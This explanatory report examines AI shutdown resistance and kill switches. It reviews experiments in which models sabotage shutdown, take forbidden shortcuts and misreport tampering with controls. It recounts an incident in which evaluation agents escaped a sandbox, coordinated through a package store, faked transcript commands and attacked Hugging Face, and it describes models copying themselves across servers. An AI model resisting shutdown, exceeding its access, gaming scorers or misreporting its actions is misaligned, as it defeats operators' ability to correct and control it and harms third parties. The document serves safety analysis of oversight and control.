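Researchers have offered four main explanations for shutdown resistance. They lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the conditions.

| Explanation | Instructions clearly put shutdown first | Shutdown comes after the task is finished | The model faces permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to finish the task | Some resistance remains | Resistance ends | Little change |
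| Conflicting instructions | Resistance ends | Resistance ends | Little change |
| Role-play or recognition of a test | Depends on the story or puzzle | Depends on the story or puzzle | Resistance rises if it suits the story |
| Preference for survival | Some resistance remains | Resistance remains | Resistance rises |

In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested all three changes in a close copy of Palisade's experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When told beforehand to allow shutdown, the model complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000. It still complied every time when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and also when the order came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied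 in every run under the same conditions.

A participant in a project run by BlueDot, which offers courses in AI safety, repeated part of this work on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 runs with DeepMind's. Seeing no resistance in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For the 1,000 runs on Gemini, that upper limit is closer to 0.3%.

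Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while the DeepMind team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless attempts to save results or submit early. By DeepMind's standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 93% of runs when it had no warning. In Palisade's first count, the same model sabotaged shutdown in nine of 100 runs.

DeepMind's results match the predictions for conflicting instructions in every column of the table. Its researchers concluded that the experiment pointed to a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and gave little evidence that the model had its own agenda. But they found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than theirs, and Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time under an instruction that most people would find clear. According to ScienceAlert, Palisade's researchers favour the explanation that models resist because of a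 drive to complete the task.

One reader of the DeepMind analysis objected that clear instructions do not remove the underlying problem. The model had still inferred that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, much as Omohundro predicted, and developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about a single task was enough to explain the results, and that nothing in them pointed to a general habit of self-preservation. They can both be right, but the objection matters more for an operator, since an emergency may be a case that nobody covered in the instructions.

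The evidence that current AI systems prefer to survive is mixed. When Palisade's researchers warned models that they were the only copy and would never run again, resistance rose substantially in every model tested, but the researchers suspected that the models had recognised the warning as fiction. A similar threat from DeepMind had no effect once the instructions were clear, so any such preference seems weak enough for a clear instruction to override.

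In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the conditions more systematically. They gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The shortcuts included tampering with controls that would shut down a machine or training run, and taking another team's budget. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

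The rate rose from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210 when the researchers blocked the approved procedure, leaving only the shortcut to complete the task. Calling the task critical made no difference, and describing the stakes as existential lowered the rate by half a percentage point. One would expect this pattern from a drive to finish the task. Most of the models that took a shortcut had tried the approved procedure first.

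Role-play and test recognition are harder to rule out. In 89% of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro was warned and still failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. But models in Anthropic's simulations showed more self-preserving behaviour when they wrote that they believed the situation was real, so role-play cannot easily explain everything.

A drive to finish the task also does not explain Song's results, because finishing it would have shut the other model down. Her prompts did not stress the importance of the goal either. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. The team's possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve models, but Song said they do not know which is correct.

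### Tests on newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of newer models. They took recordings of software work, cut each off at a random point, inserted a request to stop and recorded the model's response. The six requests ranged from a plain order to a warning that the budget was nearly spent. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Postponing, refusing or carrying on with the work counted as a failure.

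In 63,000 tests on seven models, the failure rate was 0.8% for programming tasks, 3.6% for command-line tasks and 1.4% for recorded conversations with real developers. Four models never failed in the conversations. Most models failed far more often when the researchers removed the signature check, as the command-line figures show. The last column counts runs in which a model obeyed a fake request that the researchers planted in its data, so lower is better there too.

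| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

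Without a signature check, a model must risk either ignoring its operator or obeying an attacker. Fable 5 mostly avoided obeying attackers but ignored its operator in almost a quarter of tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reverse. Some apparent shutdown resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion, and training it away without adding a signature check would make the agent easier for intruders to stop.

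The check did not prevent every failure. In the conversations with real developers, 61% of failures, or just under 1% of all tests in that setting, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. When models gave a reason, it often concerned unfinished work. Kimi K3 answered one budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three settings, failures were least common when models were told that the task was cancelled, presumably because they had nothing left to finish. Stated reasons are weak evidence, however, and models gave none for about half of the failures on the programming tasks.

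Biyani and colleagues also asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The tests built on real conversations scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use, while the other two sets of tests scored at least 0.95. So the low failure rate in the tests built on real conversations is unlikely to be only the result of models recognising a test and behaving well. But the researchers blocked every command the models proposed and gave them no shutdown mechanism to tamper with, so these tests do not show whether newer models would repeat what o3 did.

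Developers' reports add some indirect evidence. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. The test measures how often someone might need to stop an agent, but does not show whether the agent would comply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

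Such scores are harder to trust when models recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Google DeepMind (2025) has extended its safety framework to cover future models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down.

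### From the tests to an emergency

In an emergency, an operator should be able to shut down an agent without its agreement. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, would cut off even a model that ignored every order. The failure rates for newer models matter when the off-switch is only a message to the agent. If an operator sent that message to 1,000 agents and 1.4% ignored it, 14 would keep running. Palisade's results matter when an agent can alter the shutdown mechanism. In both cases, the remedy is a switch that works without the agent's cooperation and that the agent cannot alter.

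An agent that cannot reach the switch may still influence the person who controls it. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their tests. In one trial by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a Gemini model changed the controls that would have shut down a training run, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. An operator who relied on that report would have had no reason to act, though the researchers caution that such mismatches do not prove deliberate deception.

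These experiments also used models pursuing goals given in their prompts. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more, and Biyani and colleagues recommend running their tests on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

To find out whether models resist shutdown for its own sake, researchers would have to rule out the other explanations in the same experiment. The agent would have finished its task, received a clear and verified instruction to allow shutdown, and seen no sign that it was being tested. It would also need an easy way to affect the operator's decision, such as writing the status report that the operator reads. Researchers could then compare a permanent shutdown with a short pause. If agents concealed more before the shutdown than before the pause, unfinished work and conflicting instructions could not explain the difference.

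Showing that an agent very rarely resists shutdown would take much more testing. If an agent never interfered with shutdown in 30,000 independent trials, researchers could be 95% confident that its true rate of interference was below about one in 10,000. This would hold only for situations like those tested, and only if the agent behaved the same way when it did not suspect a test.

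## Can a person notice and decide in time?

An agent that would obey any order to stop still keeps running until somebody gives the order. Whether people can give it in time depends on how fast the harm develops and whether they understand the warnings they get. OpenAI's staff had weeks of warnings before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the staff learned of the attack only after it was over. Failures in financial markets have left people far less time, in one case only seconds.

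### The warnings at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI let them install software from Artifactory, a package store it hosted internally. Agents in earlier training runs had discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory and make it fetch web pages for them.

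An internal team saw some of this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The team observed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone stopped the runs.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. OpenAI reports in its technical report on the incident that responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have considered the activity normal because the run was a hacking test.

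Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

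Agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight on 8 July (all times for this incident are in UTC). They obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's production machines at 04:38 on 11 July, and the attack continued until 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert during those days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

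OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, concerned an attack on its own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the early hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and later that day they blocked the test altogether. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

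The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, so a killswitch engineer who worked office hours would have missed them.

### Noticing and deciding

Some of the delay arose because nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, and some because people who knew did not stop them.

| Period | Length | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator access, 26 June, to the first alert, 27 June | At most 28 hours | Noticing |
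| Alert on 27 June to taking Artifactory offline, 5 July | 8 days | Deciding |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July, to the next alert, 19 July | 11½ days | Noticing |
| Alert on 19 July to stopping the first runs | 5½ hours | Investigating and deciding |

In June, staff traced an alert to its source but let the run continue. Stopping it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, and agents found another way out within about a day of the restart. To prevent the attack, somebody had to recognise that the agents were working together and would probably look for another route.

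After 8 July, OpenAI's staff had no decision to make because they had no warning. The company already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but did not apply it to these evaluations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", which evidently did not include a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

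Agents also did harm during the five and a half hours on 19 July. They read 956 secrets from a store of OpenAI's credentials, including some belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine running Artifactory.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this history. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. But it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, so the account of the alerts and of the advice on 27 June comes only from OpenAI. The company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, though it could have left others out.

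METR's experience also shows how hard it is to understand such an incident quickly. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, but they still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not explain why many of the attacking agents, including the main coordinators they had identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July.

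### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

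Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody can show that the alarm is false, whereas in June the run continued because nobody made a convincing case for stopping it. The change matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be half an hour after an alert.

A simple calculation supports the stricter standard. Suppose that letting a real attack continue does 100 times as much harm as a needless pause. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, pausing has the lower expected harm when 100p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 1%, so a responder who waits until an attack seems more likely than not has waited much too long.

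But the rule might not have settled the case of 27 June. The alert was correct in the sense that the port sweep really happened, but a responder could still have called it a false positive because a sweep is normal in a hacking test. The rule also covers only the most severe alerts, and somebody has to decide which alerts those are. OpenAI is still writing its framework for when staff must escalate an alert.

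Completing a stop can also take longer than 30 minutes. The monitor must first detect the activity. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detection, though a severe alert may reach them sooner. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to assess the alert. Once they decide to stop the system, doing so takes up to 35 seconds for one research job under Control Room, and much longer for a whole family of models. In July, nine days after containment began, OpenAI found a copy of the model that it still had to shut down.

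Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That averages about 80 every half hour. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about 160 every half hour, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. If the notification and the assessment each took their full 30 minutes, the agents could take about 320 actions at that pace before anyone had to pause them.

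These figures include only the actions Hugging Face could recover and do not measure harm. Many of the actions would have achieved little alone. The agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to controlling parts of several clusters, and more than three days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's first secrets. A response within 30 minutes, or even an hour, would have been quick enough for this attack if the alarm had come early.

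OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after improving its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the next incident will be a better test. The estimate also doesn't cover whether the team would have acted on the page. Staff received an alert in June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue.

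Having a person approve each action beforehand would have avoided the delay, but it would have been impractical at this scale. At one approval a minute, 17,600 actions would take 293 hours. OpenAI has another model that reviews risky actions before its coding agents carry them out, and blocks them or asks the user. The company had not used this reviewer in the evaluation, but when it later ran the reviewer on a sample of records from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions.

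### When people have minutes or seconds

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the fault in its 2013 order against the company. Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, a new type of order activated old code that Knight had stopped using years before. The old code no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. Knight's system made about four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

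Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Engineers looked for the fault as the system traded. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff when a serious problem arose.

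Knight lost roughly $10 million for every minute the fault ran. If the losses built up evenly, a firm that took the full 30 minutes allowed by OpenAI's rule would still have lost about $300 million. The engineers would have done better to stop the system before diagnosing it, since they could see, without knowing which code was faulty, that the firm was trading far too much.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 left even less time. US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report published that September by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, fell 1.7% in the 15 seconds before 2:45:28 pm. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. After trading resumed, its price steadied and then began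 to recover. Nobody could have noticed the fall, decided on a pause and ordered it within those 15 seconds.

The report found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, but the sequence does not prove that the pause caused the recovery. The pause applied to only one contract, and many individual shares kept falling. The exchanges and the industry regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those moments earlier.

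The exchange's rule could act so quickly because it only had to check whether the price had moved past a fixed limit. No single number measures how dangerous an AI agent is, but some warning signs are nearly as simple to check, such as an agent without internet permission reaching a public website. On 8 July, the agents' first successful connection was to a public bug tracker. The request went through Artifactory, which had permission to go online for software packages, so an automatic rule to catch it would have had to check which addresses Artifactory was contacting and on whose behalf.

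### People who watch machines

The engineer in the joke advertisement stands beside the servers all day, waiting for something that may never happen. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals on their screens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps and respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

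If a monitor pages staff when something goes wrong, they don't have to watch the system themselves, but they may trust the monitor too much. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system checked the engines for faults. People caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. A monitor that works consistently could make its operators worse at catching its mistakes.

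Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice over other evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) compared students who had an automated aid during a simulated flight task with students who did not. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

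These were laboratory tasks, and most of the participants were not professionals. An experienced security engineer handling a real incident might do better, but will often have to rely on AI to make sense of the alert, because nobody can read a thousand long transcripts in 30 minutes. If an AI summary wrongly described the activity as harmless, automation bias would make the engineer more likely to dismiss the alarm.

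Doing without AI would probably be worse. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first detected the intrusion and that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. But when the company first sent the attack logs to commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A problem like that could easily use up a responder's 30 minutes, so operators need to test their tools before an emergency.

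### Stopping without waiting for a person

OpenAI's stated "end goal" is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company repeated this aim in a letter to two members of Congress in September. For now, people still make the decision. As an intermediate step, OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it paged did not respond within a short time.

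An automatic stop can act at once, before a person can dismiss the alarm because it came from a hacking test. But it depends entirely on the monitor, which can raise false alarms or miss real dangers. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent jobs a day and one of them is dangerous (the figures here are invented). It can use a sensitive monitor, which flags 1% of the harmless jobs, or a less sensitive one, which flags 0.1% of them but is more likely to miss the dangerous job.

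| Monitor | False alarms a day | Chance of missing the dangerous job | Staff time, at 30 minutes per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | About 100 | 10% | 50 hours |
| Strict | About 10 | 40% | 5 hours |

If every alarm stops a job automatically, the better choice of monitor depends on how bad a missed dangerous job is compared with a needless stop. If a needless stop counts as 1 and a missed dangerous job as L, the sensitive monitor's errors add up to 100 + 0.1L a day on average, and the strict monitor's add up to 10 + 0.4L. These totals are equal when L is 300, so the company should accept the extra false alarms if missing the dangerous job is more than 300 times as bad as a needless stop.

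If people check each alarm first, the sensitive monitor takes 50 hours of staff time a day, and about 99% of the alarms are false. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss the real one too. The strict monitor takes less staff time, but 40% of the time it raises no alarm for the dangerous job.

Automatic stopping would have made a difference between 8 and 19 July only if OpenAI had also had a monitor that raised the alarm. Operators cannot assume that a monitor will do so, because Anthropic's published tests show that even a leading developer's monitoring can miss a large share of staged attacks.

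Agents might also interfere with the records that a monitor reads. METR found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent had faked a command, running one while the transcript showed another. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people, and the steps they took to set this up were still visible. OpenAI says that no such tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different records. An automatic stop would need a record of the agent's actions that the agent could not alter.

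The best arrangement for tests like ExploitGym is probably to pause the agent automatically and then have a person decide whether it may continue. A false alarm would cause a short delay, and the agent could do nothing further while staff investigated. This would be harder to justify for an agent running hospital equipment or in the middle of a large trade, because a sudden pause could itself do harm. Operators of such systems would need to plan a safe way to pause them.

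People would still need good judgment when restarting the agent. OpenAI is setting clearer rules about who may approve a restart, which seems at least as important as making the stop faster. On 5 July its staff had already taken Artifactory offline, so they could decide what to fix and when to resume without the pressure of a running attack. They restarted the evaluations two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing.

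## Does switching off the machine end the danger?

Stopping a machine ends the danger only if everything harmful depends on that machine. This is nearly true of a single agent running on its operator's servers, but less true as the model, or the software around it, spreads to machines the operator doesn't control.

| Case | What people must stop | Who controls it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
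| One agent on its operator's servers | The harness, its access to the model and its credentials | The operator | Payments, altered records, and programs the agent left behind |
| A model served from many data centres | Every running copy, and the software that restarts copies | The host company | Overlooked copies and stored weights |
| A harness that can switch models | The harness, or its accounts with every model provider | Whoever runs the harness, and each provider separately | Other copies of the harness |
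| Published or stolen weights | Every machine running them | Whoever has the file | The file |
| A program that copies itself | Every copy, faster than new ones appear | The owners of the affected machines | Any copy that people miss |

### What one agent leaves behind

An operator can stop a single agent by shutting down its harness, but this does not reverse anything the agent has done. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete, and whether it can still be stopped. Likewise, preventing further changes to customer records does not correct the earlier ones.

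Businesses can prepare to limit the damage an agent did before it was stopped. If a bank held an agent's payments for an hour before releasing them, stopping the agent within that hour could still keep the money from leaving. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, a guide from an accountants' professional body, recommends keeping backups on disconnected drives that the agent cannot access. Businesses can use backups to restore deleted files, but they can't take back an email that somebody has read.

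An agent can also leave software running. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents put a script on Hugging Face's production machines. According to OpenAI, the script checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, carried them out and uploaded the results. The script was ordinary code that needed no model, so it could have kept checking the dataset even if OpenAI had stopped all its agents. The agents would have sent no more commands, but the script presumably would have carried out commands from anyone else who could write to the dataset.

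Leftover material can also help the next agent. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and code for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used these to make themselves administrators again. Cancelling their passwords would have achieved little, because they could create new ones until somebody replaced the key.

### A model in many data centres

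A company that serves a model to the public usually runs copies of it in several data centres. The Indian Express (2026) points out that these centres also have backup systems to save their work in an outage. Backups make pulling the plug less effective. When one site loses power, routing software sends requests to copies elsewhere, and other software may start new copies to handle the load. Unless engineers have planned for an emergency stop, their systems will treat the shutdown as a fault and restore service. The operator therefore has to stop the running copies and also remove the model from the software that assigns work to the machines.

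Even when one company controls all of this, it may be too large to know where every copy is. OpenAI dates its first containment measures to 20 July. By 23 July, its staff had reported that all workloads involving the family of research models behind most of the attack were shut down, and the company had locked away the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family.

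A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training, so this one may have differed from the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", which may be why staff overlooked it in a search that involved teams across the company and regular reports to its executives. Searching for a system that was trying to hide would probably be harder.

A small chance of missing each copy of a model adds up quickly when there are many copies. If a company runs a model in 50 places and its staff have a 98% chance of finding each one, independently of the rest, they have only about a 36% chance of finding all 50.

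OpenAI has since said it is developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task. It has also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. A central register such as Control Room should also help, but only with jobs that appear in it, so somebody still needs to compare it with what the chips are running.

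### A harness with a spare model

Even if a company finds and stops every copy of its model, an agent that used the model may keep running on another. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a model is like an actor and the harness is like the stage. He said that if OpenAI cut off his harness, he could connect it to Anthropic, then to a model from Amazon, Google or xAI, and then to a Chinese one. Businesses have a legitimate reason to build harnesses this way, because it keeps their software working when one provider has an outage.

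Nguyen added that a harness needs only 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet, often on several computers. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch worked. His conclusion seems too strong for most cases, because the harness needs a machine to run on and an account with each provider, and investigators can often trace both. The replacement model may also refuse the task or do it badly. But Nguyen is right that no single provider can stop such an agent, and a provider that cuts one off may only send it to a competitor with weaker monitoring.

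The organisation running the agent is in a better position, because it can control what the harness connects to. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, published advice on this on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and warns that this may take more than stopping the agent's own process. Its recommendations amount to a switch with several parts:

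1. Before using the agent, put it in a sandbox that blocks network connections by default, and allow only the few it needs.
2. Give it an identity of its own and credentials that expire quickly, so that staff can pick out its activity and withdraw its access.
3. In an incident, restrict its network access so that it cannot reach other systems.
4. Break the connection between the agent and the machines that run its model.

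If the list of permitted connections includes only one model provider, the harness has no spare model to switch to. The NCSC also advises keeping the agent, its supporting services and the model on separate infrastructure where possible. Staff could then cut off one agent without taking the model away from everybody else.

This protects an organisation from its own agents, but not from someone who builds a harmful agent and ignores the advice. The permitted connections can also be the weak point. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a service they were allowed to use. The NCSC warns that agents may find such weaknesses and recommends several layers of isolation. At the strictest of its four levels of network restriction, the agent has no outside connection and its model runs locally, so there is something close to a single plug to pull.

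### Published or stolen weights

A developer's off-switch works through machines that the developer controls, so it doesn't affect weights that other people have downloaded. The developer can take down the original file but cannot recall the copies. If a thief takes the weights, fewer people may have them, and the police might recover every copy if they act before the thief passes them on.

Running a stolen or published model can take little equipment. Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2026, runs on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2020. Its weights are about 27 billion numbers, which at two bytes each make a file of about 54 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive.

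Because nobody can control every copy of a file, some researchers propose controlling the chips instead. In 2024, Girish Sastry and colleagues argued that computing power makes a good point of control. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* quotes their description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Only a few companies make the chips, and those chips are physical objects that people can count. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed an "operating license" for chips in the same year. A scheme combining the two proposals would work roughly like this:

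1. The manufacturer adds a secure component to each advanced chip. The component holds a cryptographic certificate, which serves as a digital licence that outsiders cannot forge.
2. The chip runs only while its licence is valid.
3. The licence expires after a set period, and the chip's owner has to get a new one from a regulator.
4. If the owner lets a model run out of control, the regulator revokes the licence or refuses to renew it, and the chip stops.
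5. If somebody tampers with the chip to avoid the check, the chip disables itself.

If licences last 30 days, a refusal to renew could take up to 30 days to stop a chip, and 15 on average. Revoking a licence is quicker, but the order has to reach the chip, and a thief running stolen weights could block it by keeping the chip offline. A one-day licence would shorten the delay, but a breakdown at the licensing office could then stop every chip in the scheme within a day. HotHardware also notes that the switch would be a tempting target for hackers, and that repressive governments could use it against projects they disliked.

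The regulator would also have to know which chips to stop. This would be easy if the model were in a known data centre, but hard if someone had stolen it and was running it on a few chips they claimed to be using for something else.

No such scheme was in general operation in 2026, and Axios still described the operating licence as a proposal in September. Existing versions of the mechanism need hardening, and CNAS says countries would also have to coordinate to get it into every cutting-edge chip. The Indian Express reported that building kill switches into chips could take years, because designers would have to avoid making the chips slower. A scheme that began with new chips would also miss those already in use, including the A100s that can run Qwen3.6-27B.

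### Programs that copy themselves

The hardest case is a program that breaks into other people's machines and installs itself there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research, 2026) reports a test of whether current models can do this. The researchers told an agent to break into a server, take its login details, and install a model there with the software needed to run it as an agent. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The paper's success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

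| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT models had to install a copy of Qwen because their own weights stay on their developers' machines. Their scores show that they can break in and set up a model, which is most of the work of self-copying, but a hosted model would first have to steal its own weights. Even so, Claude's success rate at installing Qwen rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

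The researchers also had a model copy itself over the internet, using rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine and then left it alone. It broke into the American machine, installed a copy of itself and started it. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. Each copy had its own weights, so unplugging the first machine would not have stopped the others.

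The conditions were much easier than they would be in a real outbreak. Air and colleagues controlled the target machines, gave each one a simple weakness and no other defences, and set up each machine to point to the next target. Every target also had a powerful enough chip, which most computers lack. Because the models were instructed to copy themselves, the results show only what they can do when asked. They do not show whether models tend to copy themselves or could spread among well-defended machines.

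Whether such a program spreads depends on the average number of successors each copy produces, just as in Fermi's reactor. To replace itself before defenders remove it, a copy needs about 17 attempts if 6% succeed, or about three if 33% succeed. If defenders hold the average number of successors below one, the outbreak eventually dies out. With an average of 0.95, a single original would lead to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 copies in all before the spread ended. Defenders therefore don't have to remove every copy on the same day, but one that they miss could find a group of weaker machines and start the growth again.

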